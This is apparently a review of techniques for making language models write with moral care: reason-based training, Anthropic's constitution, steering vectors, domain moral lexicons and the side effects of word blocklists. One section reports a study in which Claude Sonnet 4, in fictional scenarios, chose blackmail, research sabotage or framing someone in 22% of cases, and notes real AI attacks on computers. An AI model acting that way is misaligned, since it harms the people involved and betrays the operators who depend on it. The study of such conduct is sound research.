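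Whichever column is right, training improved on prompting for social bias much more in the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, than in a model with four billion. The smallest model scored between 0.53 and 0.73 when prompted and between 0.95 and 0.99 after the better kind of training. The larger model scored between 0.88 and 0.94 when prompted and between 0.90 and 0.97 after that training. On a third test, which used harmful replies that users had tricked a model into giving, both models gained about equally. Training on the two procedures together raised the share of harmless revisions from 57% to 90% for the smallest model and from 60% to 94% for the larger one.

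Chen and colleagues also tested whether the rewriting depends on the diagnosis. They replaced the harmful actions the model had identified with random ones and measured how closely the new reply resembled the original harmful content. The similarity rose from 0.66 to 0.72, so the model removed less of the harm when it had the wrong diagnosis. Supplying the correct moral foundations improved the model's performance at judging replies only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.676. The foundations may matter less than the plain description of actions and consequences.

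The project's website, *Moral Reasoning in Large Language Models*, offers six of the trained models and sample inputs. One of its examples of harmful language is advice to kill an opponent quickly, from a passage about a competitive game where players receive random races and units. Killing the opponent's units is presumably the point of the game. The models need domain knowledge, as does a word list that counts "harm reduction" as harm.

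### Anthropic's constitution and training on reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also trains on explanations, at a much larger scale. In January 2026 it published a new version of the document that describes how Claude should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude’s Constitution* that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". It is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. The earlier version was a list of separate principles, whereas the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, sums up this approach as teaching the chatbot how to think and not just what to do.

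The best evidence for this approach comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which placed a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on different sets of sample conversations.

| Training material | Size in tokens | Unethical actions |
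|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| The AI declines to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI declines and explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues obtained the explanations by adding an instruction to the prompt of the model that wrote the sample answers. The most effective instruction told it to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the new model learned to answer this way without being told. The same method can make the effects of other good prompts last after the prompts are removed. Repeating some of the comparisons with 8,000 conversations in every set gave similar results, so the amount of material doesn't explain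 the difference.

The advice conversations are the most interesting case because they are so unlike the test, where Claude must act on a dilemma of its own rather than just discuss a user's. The most important step in preparing this material was having a model reread each answer next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it to fit. Without this step, the rate of unethical actions was 19%.

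Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their experiments don't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because the better answers were probably also more careful and used more moral vocabulary. A set of answers with the same vocabulary but no argument would have been a useful control. Still, vocabulary alone is an unlikely explanation, since the test measured whether the model committed blackmail, not how it discussed it.

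They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Further reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement.

### How far the training carries over

A model's success on a test can be misleading if its training resembled the test. Training on conversations in which the AI declined to misbehave lowered the rate of misbehavior in similar situations but did not improve the model's results in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

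In December, seven months after Kutasov's results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, which by then was also investigating real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers. The team's experience deserves more weight than a low score in three kinds of fictional situation.

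OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result. A model given documents about misaligned AI systems partway through its training behaved worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, documents about well-behaved AI systems produced about the same scores as documents about badly behaved ones. Later training may explain why this result differs from Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the improvement lasted by using reinforcement learning that itself targeted harmless behaviour, which would help to preserve it.

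These studies examined how a model acts and did not measure whether it writes a kinder leaflet. But the contrast between reasons and surface features applies to writing too. A leaflet about missed visits might open with "We care about you and support your recovery, but two missed visits end your treatment" or with "Call us and we will find another time". A reward based on a care lexicon would favour the first. A training example could instead explain that patients who expect a reprimand often don't call back, so the leaflet should begin with how to rebook. The model could apply that reason to a letter about unpaid bills, where none of the same words occur.

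### Adding a direction to the internal states

Steering avoids retraining. To find a direction for care, a researcher feeds the model some texts about care and some texts about other things, and subtracts the average internal states at one of the network's layers:

v = (mean state for care texts) − (mean state for contrast texts)

The researcher usually scales v to length one. During generation, a program then adds a multiple of it to the state h:

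h′ = h + αv

Suppose each state had only two numbers, and the states averaged (3, 2) for the care texts and (0, 2) for the others. The difference is (3, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (1, 0). With α = 2, adding αv changes a state of (1, 4) to (3, 4), and the model computes its next word from the new state. A negative α moves the state in the opposite direction. A steering vector changes the generator's internal states, whereas the moral direction that Schramowski and colleagues derived from a list of verbs came from a separate model and only scored the text.

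Yu and colleagues built such vectors for 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using about 200 short scenarios for each moral foundation and the layer of each model that responded best. They measured how the models' answers to a moral questionnaire changed as the push grew stronger. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed almost linearly with the strength of the push. The models kept their performance on a general knowledge test with pushes in either direction of up to 0.20 times the size of the state.

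The vectors also changed untargeted answers. Steering towards loyalty, authority or sanctity was associated with more conservative political views, similarly to prompts built on those values. How strongly a model responded to the vectors depended on how its maker had trained it. Chat training made Llama and Mistral models more responsive but made Qwen models two to four times less responsive, so builders can't reuse a steering strength that works for one model on another.

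*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* reports a failure of the same basic method. The researchers compared six models with 1,282 Norwegians who had answered a moral questionnaire. They built their steering vectors from a single pair of contrasting prompts and added them at a fixed layer in the middle of the network. Steering left little difference between the foundations' scores instead of raising the score of the chosen one. A single pair also captures accidental differences between its two prompts, which average out across 200 scenarios, so this result is weak evidence against more carefully built vectors.

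A simple prompt describing the respondent as an adult Norwegian, without naming any moral values, did better, bringing the three usable models 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian average. The other three models had failed an attention check and gave nearly the same answer to every question. Even the usable models were unstable. Reversing the order of the answer scale alone cut one model's distance from the Norwegian average from 5.42 to 2.80.

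### Vectors made from moral dictionaries

*The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of English and Chinese, is the most relevant to word lists because it builds its vectors from moral lexicons. The words come from the Moral Foundations Dictionary and a Chinese counterpart that includes local concepts such as filial piety. A language model used them to write pairs of sentences, each pair with the same opening but different endings of similar length and structure. In one pair, the narrator is at an animal shelter and shows either compassion by volunteering or apathy by ignoring the animals. The vector for each moral foundation is the average internal state for the virtuous endings minus the average for the opposing endings.

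Llama 3.1 continued neutral openings, and GPT-5 judged the results. Over 85% of the continuations were virtuous when the model was steered strongly towards virtue, compared with fewer than 20% when it was steered equally strongly the other way. In one example, an injured bird falls from a tree. The unsteered model wrote that this was a sign of something wrong, while the steered model wrote that a little girl picked the bird up to help it.

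The girl's act changes the story's events, not only its vocabulary, so this is some of the best evidence that a lexicon can improve what happens in a text, though it is still thin. GPT-5 judged only whether a continuation was virtuous, so the percentages would not show whether a story was dull or preachy. Another steered continuation, "I bowed down with reverence", names its virtue outright, as did the sentences used to make the vector. Hu and colleagues did not compare their vectors with ones made from moral situations without dictionary words, so it is unclear what the dictionaries added.

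The two languages gave partly different results. A detector trained on Chinese sentences about care recognized English ones about 28 percentage points better than the English detector recognized Chinese ones. For sanctity, the English detector transferred better, by about 30 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gap for care arises because the Confucian idea of benevolence is broader than the Western idea of avoiding harm. That is plausible, but the Chinese and English sentences also came from different dictionaries, and that difference alone could produce such a gap.

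They also found that a constant push can favour the wrong value. If a son kills the swindler who robbed an elderly woman of her savings, the act may count as loyalty and as harm at once, and a push towards loyalty might excuse it. Their solution sets the strength for each foundation f separately:

α_f = max(0, P_f − 0.2) × λ

P_f is a detector's estimate, based on the internal state, of the probability that the text involves that foundation's vice, and λ is the overall strength of the push. At a probability of 0.7 the push is half of λ, and below 0.2 there is none. With this method, 19.7% of attempts to extract harmful content succeeded and the model wrongly refused 2% of harmless requests. Both rates were lower than the unsteered model's. The detector picks the right one of ten virtues and vices only 65.6% of the time, so the push will often go in an unhelpful direction on individual texts.

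### Setting an exact mixture of two outlooks

Some users may want a model to weigh two moral outlooks in a given proportion. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, developed a method for utilitarian and deontological reasoning. They first looked for places in the network where the same components feed both kinds of reasoning before the paths separate, and blocked one path at a time. Comparing the resulting states gave two directions, u for utilitarian and d for deontological. For desired shares α_U and α_D, the program makes the smallest change to the state that satisfies

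k(d − u) · h′ = ln(α_D / α_U)

where k is a scaling constant. For 80% utilitarian reasoning, the right side is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. If the left side currently stands at 0.5, the program has to lower it by 1.89. The user sets a percentage and does not have to guess a strength.

The table compares this with a prompt that states the desired weights. It gives the average probability, in percent, that a Llama 2 model labeled its own reasoning utilitarian rather than deontological.

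| Requested utilitarian share | With the prompt | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 80 | 99 | 83 |
| 60 | 76 | 62 |
| 40 | 10 | 41 |
| 20 | 0 | 17 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The prompt's effect was almost all-or-nothing. It was at least as accurate as steering at the two extreme settings but far off at those in between, which agrees with the earlier finding that the strongest value in a prompt tends to dominate. Across all eleven settings, the prompt missed the target by an average of 15 percentage points and steering by 2. On a second model, Vicuna, the average errors were 17 and 5 points.

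Although the method generally succeeded, blocking the deontological path in Vicuna reduced the utilitarian share from 81% to 61%, when it was supposed to increase it. Yuan and colleagues call this a milder response, but the change was in the wrong direction. The later stages of the method corrected it. All the models in the study are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may follow the prompt better.

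The main measure is also superficial because it is based on the word that follows "From a" at the start of the answer. An answer can open with "From a utilitarian perspective" and then give arguments based on duty. Yuan and colleagues report that a human evaluation supported their method, which is somewhat reassuring.

A change in a model's questionnaire answers doesn't show that its free text has improved. A model that rates compassion as extremely relevant may still write a leaflet that opens with the fee for missed appointments. Of the four steering studies, only Hu and colleagues' study used generated stories as its main measure of behaviour, and another language model judged those stories.

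### When training or steering is worth the cost

A clinic that needs one leaflet has no reason to train a model or steer its internal states. A prompt takes minutes to write, works with the strongest commercial models, and anyone on the staff can correct it. Training and steering become worth considering when a prompt is not enough.

Training helps most clearly with small models. A hospital may want to run a small model on its own computers to keep patient data in the building, but such a model may follow moral instructions badly. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, models with one to four billion parameters corrected toxic and harmful replies much better after training than when they were only prompted, although the largest of them improved little on social bias. A larger model can also write the training examples. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* reports that small models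 acquired moral competence in this way, without needing extra computation when in use.

Training also suits a long standard, because putting a 20,000-word document in the prompt would add roughly 27,000 tokens to every request. Companies with millions of users also need the model to follow the standard when a user's instructions conflict with it, which a prompt alone rarely guarantees. But mistakes in training are slow to correct. If the clinic discovers that its reward favoured flattering replies, it has to fix the reward, retrain the model and repeat its tests.

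Steering is useful in fewer cases. Adding a vector requires almost no computation, and a builder can change its strength from one request to the next. This helps in research, or in a product that needs a 60 to 40 mixture of two outlooks. Someone who only wants more compassion should first try asking for it in words. With steering, the builder must find a suitable layer and strength, check that the vector doesn't damage the model's general abilities, and repeat this work whenever the model changes.

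## Building a lexicon for one domain

A clinic that decides against training or steering a model can still list the words its leaflets should use and avoid. It can start from a general moral lexicon, but such a lexicon scores "harm reduction" as harm, so someone has to decide which entries to change and then check whether the changes helped.

### How much moral vocabulary differs between domains

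An adapted lexicon is more useful when moral vocabulary differs more between domains. Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, measured this difference in 35,108 tweets on seven subjects: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, hate speech, the 2016 US election, MeToo and Hurricane Sandy. They trained a BERT classifier for each subject and used their method, Tomea, to compare what the classifiers had learned about individual words.

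1. For each tweet, the program removes words in different combinations and records how the classifier's prediction changes. A word's impact is its average effect. If adding "treason" to the rest of a tweet raises the probability of betrayal from 0.3 to 0.8, it contributes 0.5 in that combination.
2. The program adds up each word's impacts over all the tweets. This gives one lexicon for every virtue and vice in every domain, 70 in all.
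3. It converts the impacts to z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a word lies above or below the average word in its lexicon.
4. It compares the n words that two domains share. If a word w has the z-score a_w in one domain and b_w in the other, the distance for one virtue or vice is

m = √(Σ (a_w − b_w)²) / n

5. It combines the ten distances into one:

d = √(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₀²)

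If two betrayal lexicons shared only "treason", with z-scores of 2.6 and 24.6, and "flag", with 1.0 in both, m would be 22 / 2 = 11. Real pairs share thousands of words, most of them with similar scores, so the distances are tiny. The closest pair, the election and Hurricane Sandy, has a d of 0.046, and the most distant, All Lives Matter and hate speech, has a d of 0.068.

Individual words differ much more.

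| Word | Scored for | One domain | Another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| treason | Betrayal | All Lives Matter, 2.6 | Black Lives Matter, 24.6 |
| brotherhood | Purity | All Lives Matter, 26.9 | Black Lives Matter, 8.3 |
| embarrassing | Degradation | Hurricane Sandy, −0.1 | Baltimore protests, 27.2 |
| equality | Fairness | All Lives Matter, 21.9 | Black Lives Matter, 27.7 |

Some words also change category. "Looting" points to harm in the All Lives Matter tweets and to cheating in the election tweets. "Crook" points to cheating in the election tweets and to degradation in the MeToo tweets.

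These scores depend on both a word's meaning and how often it appears. The program adds up impacts, so a word that appears ten times as often can get about ten times the total with the same meaning. "Embarrassing" may simply have been rare in tweets about the hurricane. A change in a word's category is better evidence that its moral sense differs.

Liscio and colleagues checked the distances in two ways. They showed 159 crowd workers the top words from three domains and asked which of two domains the third resembled more. The correlation between the workers' answers and the calculated distances was 0.40, ranging from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05 for purity. They also tested each classifier on the other six domains. Classifiers generally did better on domains closer to their own (a correlation of −0.79 between distance and performance). The relation was reversed for the Baltimore and hate-speech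 tweets, probably because those sets contain so few moral examples. Only four of the hate-speech tweets express fairness. Each classifier had also trained on the other six domains before its final round on the seventh, so it had already seen text from the domains it was tested on.

The team suggests that Tomea could help researchers generate morally aligned text for a specific domain, but did not try this. More modestly, someone building a lexicon could use Tomea to decide whether one from a related domain is worth reusing.

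### Defining the domain and collecting text

A domain can be a topic, a community, a genre or a period, and this choice determines which differences the lexicon can capture. Topic seems to matter more than party in American politics. *Politicians' use of moral language is issue-specific* (2026) analysed 1.58 million posts by members of Congress and found that Democrats and Republicans used similar kinds of moral language about different issues. Both wrote of harm and care, Republicans to criticize Democratic economic policies and Democrats to criticize Trump's immigration policies. A lexicon of "Republican words" would therefore mostly detect which issues a text discusses. Community can still matter within a topic. In Tomea's subversion lexicons, "mayhem" and "overthrow" stood out for All Lives Matter, and "defiance" and "encourage" for Black Lives Matter.

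Words have more consistent meanings in a narrow domain, but there is less text to collect. The clinic might choose letters and leaflets for people in drug treatment, which is narrow enough to exclude surgery but wide enough to include other clinics' material. It should collect bad examples as well as good ones, since good leaflets would contain few of the words to avoid. Patients' complaints are a good source of those words. The collection should also include drafts from the generator, because the lexicon will be used to score them.

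When the source is a large mixed archive, the builder first has to find the relevant texts. Roy and Goldwasser (2021), in *Analysis of Nuanced Stances and Sentiment Towards Entities of US Politicians*, needed congressional tweets about gun control and immigration. They started from a collection with topic labels and scored every phrase w of up to five words by its pointwise mutual information with each topic t:

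I(w, t) = log (P(w | t) / P(w))

If "background check" makes up 0.2% of the phrases in gun-control tweets and 0.05% of those in all tweets (invented figures), its score is log 4, or 1.39. Roy and Goldwasser assigned each phrase to its highest-scoring topic, then read through the lists and removed phrases that did not belong. They counted a tweet as about a topic if it contained any phrase from that topic's list. This gave them 74,217 tweets on gun control and 87,078 on immigration.

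These domain word lists detect topics, not moral values. To identify the moral foundations, Roy and Goldwasser trained a BERT-based model that also used each tweet's topic, date and party. It reached an average F1 of 0.52 on 2,050 hand-labelled tweets, compared with 0.16 for matching words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD).

The tweets they found also show that the moral meaning of a topic word depends on the sentence around it. Republicans used "police officer" in tweets about harm when someone had shot an officer, and in tweets about care when officers were protecting families. Both parties appealed to fairness when they mentioned gun owners, but a Republican tweet argued for carrying concealed weapons across state lines, while a Democratic one argued for changing gun laws. A moral lexicon that simply listed "gun owner" under fairness could not distinguish these positions.

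A topic list is still useful alongside a moral one. If the clinic's website also covers food safety, a program can apply the drug-treatment entries only to pages that contain drug-treatment phrases.

Before reading any of the text, the builder should set aside about a fifth of it for the final test. Anyone who chooses entries after reading the test passages will overestimate how well the lexicon works.

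### Finding the entries that go wrong

The builder next runs a general lexicon on the remaining text and looks for misreadings and omissions. To find misreadings, the builder lists the most frequent matches and reads perhaps twenty uses of each. To find omissions, the builder has a few people mark passages they consider moral, then looks at those the lexicon scored as neutral. This is how the Delft students noticed that MoralStrength lacked "slap".

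Many misreadings occur when a word is part of a phrase. *How Polarized are Online Conversations about Childhood?* (2024) used MFD 2.0 to compare Democratic and Republican tweets about children. "Control" was among the most Republican moral terms. The dictionary counts it as a virtue of authority, but the tweets were about birth control and gun control. A lexicon for that domain should give each phrase its own entry, whatever score it assigns.

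Other entries need to be removed or given a new sign. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026) edited the MFD and MFD 2.0. They dropped 13 words that often appear without moral meaning, including "mother", "father", "clean", "order" and "community". They then changed the signs of some words based on how pleasant people rated them on a scale from 1 to 9. Virtue words rated below 4.5 became negative, and vice words rated above 6 became positive. For example, "war", which the dictionary lists as a virtue of loyalty, became negative.

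The rule is quick and needs no new annotation, but pleasantness is a poor guide to morality in some fields. For example, "overdose" and "withdrawal" are unpleasant words, but a leaflet written to help people in drug treatment can hardly avoid them. For a small lexicon, having people check the signs is safer.

### Proposing new words and phrases

Candidate terms can come from three sources, which tend to yield different words. One is embeddings trained on text from the domain. These can pick up local terms that outsiders wouldn't think of, but they need a lot of text and often return words with opposite meanings together.

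A language model can suggest phrases and euphemisms within minutes, even when the builder has little text. Some may be stereotypes or terms that nobody in the field uses, so the builder should keep only the suggestions that occur in the collected text.

The remaining source is word association, in which people see a word and write down what comes to mind. This can reveal judgements that writers don't spell out. For example, patients might respond to "compliance" with "blame" and "told off", associations that the clinic's own leaflets would not show.

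Ramezani and colleagues used associations on a large scale. Their data cover more than 12,000 English words, with 100 responses to each. If M of a word's T responses are on the edited list of moral terms, the word's moral relevance is

M / T

A word with 20 moral responses out of 100 scores 0.20. A second score, moral polarity, shows whether the moral responses are mostly positive or negative.

Nobody collected such responses in the 1850s, so the team reconstructed them from text:

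1. For text from the 2000s, they recorded which words appear next to each other and used BERT to compute an average vector for every word.
2. They trained a neural network to predict the association scores from a word's vector and its neighbours.
3. They applied the trained network to American texts from each decade since the 1850s.

The predictions correlated at about 0.67 with the real scores for modern words held back from training, both for relevance and for polarity. Averaged over 117 categories of words, the correlation for relevance was 0.74, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o. In the reconstruction, diseases gain moral relevance over the period and supernatural beings lose it. "Axis" peaks in the 1940s, when it named the Axis powers, and again in the 2000s, possibly because of George W. Bush's phrase "axis of evil".

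This could help someone who wants a generator to write in the moral language of another period. Its accuracy for the past is harder to judge. The team showed that diseases, political leaders and countries at war get higher scores than suitable comparisons, which is reassuring but indirect evidence. BERT was trained mostly on modern text and may apply modern associations to old sentences. The list of moral terms is also modern, and the meanings of words such as "purity" may have changed.

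### Rating candidates in context

People from the domain should then rate the candidates as they appear in sentences. Rating words in isolation, as the MoralStrength workers did, is faster, but raters then tend to judge the most familiar sense. The clinic could show each candidate in ten sentences drawn at random from its own text and ask for a rating of −1, 0 or 1 for each sentence.

Suppose "clean" describes needles in six of the ten sentences and people who have stopped using drugs in the other four. Patients rate the first use 0 and the second −1, because the second implies that other patients are dirty. The average of −0.4 fits neither use. The clinic should leave "clean" out of the lexicon and list "stay clean" and "got clean" instead.

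The choice of raters matters as much as their number. Nurses may consider "non-compliant" a neutral technical term, while patients may read it as an accusation. For leaflets, the patients' judgement should decide, since they are the readers. Keeping the two groups' ratings separate preserves such differences, which a single average would hide.

### Setting the weights

The simplest weights are 1 for a virtue and −1 for a vice, which are easy to explain and hard to get badly wrong. Averaging raters' scores allows finer distinctions, for example between "impolite" and "cruel", but five raters are too few to reliably separate 0.6 from 0.7.

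With thousands of labelled texts, a program can also calculate the weights. The two main methods both appear in work on liberty, the foundation that the older lexicons lack. One is based on embeddings. It finds seed words that are much more frequent in one set of texts than in another, then scores any word w by its similarity to both sets of seeds:

score(w) = Σ sim(w, liberty seeds) − Σ sim(w, other seeds)

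The other method passes each document's label on to its words. If "mandate" makes up 3% of the words in a text about liberty and 1% of those in a text about something else, its initial weights are 0.03 and 0.01. Scaling them to add up to one gives 0.75 for liberty and 0.25 for the rest.

Both methods greatly reduce the rating needed, but they give weight to anything that distinguishes the two sets of texts, whether or not it relates to morality.

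### How the liberty lexicons performed

In *LibertyMFD*, Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri (2022) compared 14,319 articles from the libertarian magazine *Reason* with news from AllSides, a site that collects coverage from across the political spectrum. They assumed that articles in *Reason* discuss liberty more. On a held-out fifth of the articles, a classifier using all the words identified the source with an F1 of 0.94, and classifiers using the new lexicons reached 0.98.

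That tests whether a method can tell a magazine from a news site. The *Reason* articles averaged 1,235 words and the AllSides extracts 71, so the two differed in length and genre as well as politics. The embedding method gave its highest scores to words such as "distribution" and "knowledge", which look like the vocabulary of essays, and its lowest to "Georgia", "senator" and "Iowa", which look like the vocabulary of election reports.

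The team also tried the lexicons on 1,576 Facebook comments about vaccination. Human annotators had marked 178 of them for liberty or oppression. The best version reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for a classifier using all the words. Scores varied by about 0.05 between rounds of the test, so the 0.02 difference is not a clear improvement.

*A Novel Lexicon for the Moral Foundation of Liberty* (Araque, Consoli and colleagues, 2024) used better labels. Nine people rated each of about 8,700 tweets on Black Lives Matter and the 2016 election from 1 (very libertarian) to 9 (very oppressive). The team added 100,000 posts from libertarian and conservative forums on Reddit and 57,078 articles from Wikipedia and its conservative rival Conservapedia. They built two lexicons from each of the four sources, then merged the eight by averaging the scores of words that appeared in at least 40% of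 them.

The table gives the F1 of classifiers using each lexicon on held-out text. For the tweets, the classifiers had to distinguish liberty or oppression from neutral text. For the other two sources, they had to distinguish the libertarian side from the conservative one, with Wikipedia counted as libertarian. Guessing would give an F1 of about 0.50 in all four.

| Words the classifier used | Black Lives Matter | Election | Reddit | Encyclopedias |
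|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 frequent words, no lexicon | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Own-source lexicon, from document labels | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Own-source lexicon, from embeddings | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Best lexicon from another source | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Merged lexicon | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Araque and colleagues expected each source's own lexicon to perform best. It did so only for Reddit and the encyclopedias, and only slightly, on a task that was again to identify a source. On the tweets, where people had judged the moral content, almost all results were close to chance. The comparison also favors the "best" lexicon from another source, because it is the highest scorer of six and its score partly reflects luck.

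Across all the tests, including two on vaccination comments, the merged lexicon ranked higher on average than any single lexicon, and only a classifier that used all eight lexicons at once beat it. The lexicon that the document method built from Reddit came close behind. The amount of text may explain this, since the same method drew 10,881 words from Reddit but only 724 from the Black Lives Matter tweets.

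These results concern detection, not generation, but they are evidence against replacing a general lexicon with a small domain one. A builder with a few thousand texts should probably keep the general entries that work and override only those that people in the domain have found wrong. The test on held-out text should compare the edited lexicon with the unedited one, using passages that people have labelled for moral content. If the edits don't improve the match with those labels, they have no demonstrated value for scoring.

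### A tuned word list and a strong language model

A lexicon that improves on another lexicon may still add nothing to a better scorer. In the MoVa experiments, Chen and colleagues tried to improve a prompted GPT-4o-mini with word lists. They started with 88 words that the MFD, MFD 2.0 and the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) have in common, then tuned the list to the model's mistakes:

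1. They found sentences that MFD 2.0 classified correctly and the model did not. Each dictionary word in such a sentence gained a point.
2. They found sentences that the model classified correctly and MFD 2.0 did not. Each dictionary word in those lost a point.
3. They removed 33 words with negative totals and added 44 from the top half of those with positive totals, which left 99.

Several of the changes were sensible. The tuning removed "control" and "refuse" from authority, both of which had misled researchers who relied on word counts. It added "healthcare", "bullied" and "victims" to care. It also removed "justice" from fairness, which is surprising but possible because a word lost points wherever the model did better without the dictionary.

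The tuned list brought no significant gain. It raised AUC in 7 of 15 comparisons (five foundations on tweets, Reddit comments and news), about as often as a useless change would by chance. The original 88 words raised it in five. A third version left the prompt alone and combined the model's probability with that of a simple classifier based on dictionary words:

combined = λ × (lexicon probability) + (1 − λ) × (model probability)

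Even with λ chosen separately for each foundation, this helped in only four.

The most likely reason is that the model had already learned what words such as "bullied" imply. A domain lexicon might still help, because the trial used a general list, tuned on three mixed sources, that contained nothing like a clinic's local terms. A model may not know that patients at one hospital call a strict methadone schedule "the leash", and an entry could supply that fact. Nobody has tested whether such entries help a strong model.

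The results for CHARM and for simple word-based classifiers suggest that weaker scorers gain more from a lexicon. Small prompted models might also benefit, since Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of only 0.59 on loyalty in Reddit comments, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o-mini. This is a guess, because Chen's team did not report giving the smaller models a lexicon.

A domain lexicon is also easy to edit. A patients' committee could read sixty entries in an afternoon, object to "non-compliant", and see how the change affects old leaflets the same day. If each entry has a note of who proposed it and why, the next committee can reconsider the decision. The clinic could also give the list to its human writers, who would understand that "stay clean" is a reason to reconsider a sentence but not always an error.

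### Rescoring the clinic sentence

The sentence "The clinic offers harm reduction and does not punish patients who relapse" scored −0.083 with the eight general care words, because "harm" counted as a vice. Suppose the clinic adds three entries: "harm reduction" as a virtue, "punish" as a vice and "not punish" as a virtue. The program matches the longest entry first and uses each word only once, so "harm" no longer counts when "reduction" follows it. The score is still the sum of the matches divided by the twelve words.

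| Lexicon | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight general words | harm (−1) | −0.083 |
| With "harm reduction" | harm reduction (+1) | 0.083 |
| With "punish" as well | harm reduction (+1), punish (−1) | 0 |
| With "not punish" as well | harm reduction (+1), not punish (+1) | 0.167 |

The phrase entry immediately corrects the sign of the score. The third row shows that a reasonable addition can undo part of this gain until another entry corrects for it. The finished lexicon also gives the sentence a different score from its opposite, "The clinic offers no harm reduction and does punish patients who relapse", which scores 0. This improves on the general word list, but the opposite sentence should score below zero because it describes refusing care and punishing patients.

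The new entry fails on the sentence "The clinic closed its harm reduction service and discharged patients who relapsed." The sentence scores 0.083, on the side of care, because "harm reduction" is part of the name of a service and the verb "closed" has no entry. Listing "discharged" as a vice would lower the score only to 0, and it would also penalize "We discharged her once she had recovered". A re-ranker using the current lexicon would rank the closure notice above "Call us and we will find another time", which contains none of the listed words and scores 0.

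## How a word list can distort text, and how to test for it

A reader can catch one mistake, such as the clinic lexicon giving a closure notice a good score, but a program that applies the same list to thousands of texts repeats it in all of them. The damage often falls on particular subjects and groups of people. Most of the evidence comes from lists and classifiers for offensive or dangerous language, which researchers have studied for this problem far more than moral lexicons.

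### Harmless text that disappears

C4 is a collection of English web pages that developers have used to train several language models. Its makers removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, which was compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this step. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, and some of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage.

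The list also removed pages in some varieties of English far more often than others. It removed 42% of pages in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures are rough because the tool that sorted pages by dialect was trained on tweets. Part of the gap probably comes from one reclaimed slur on the list, which Dodge and colleagues note is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it.

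Removing a page for a single match also removes long pages more often than short ones, because a long medical guide has many more chances to contain a listed word than a short advertisement. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430.

Replacing the list with a trained classifier doesn't solve the problem. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2, including PPLM guided by a classifier and re-ranking with ten candidates. They measured the side effects by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that named minorities. With another method, GeDi, the effect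 depended heavily on the strength of the adjustment. The unmodified model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and at GeDi's strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high.

The generated text was also worse. One pair of prompts told the same story, about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, in White-aligned and African-American English. PPLM continued the White-aligned version with "in order to get him to leave me alone" and the African-American version with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'". Crowd workers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 prompts with those of the unmodified model, and the detoxified models did worse on African-American English in topic, fluency and style.

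Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments behind all four methods. Annotators who don't know African-American English tend to mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity. Reward models can have the same fault. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that two of them, when scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups.

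Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build training collections. Xu and colleagues propose better annotation and training methods that tolerate biased labels, but concede that the best such methods are far from perfect.

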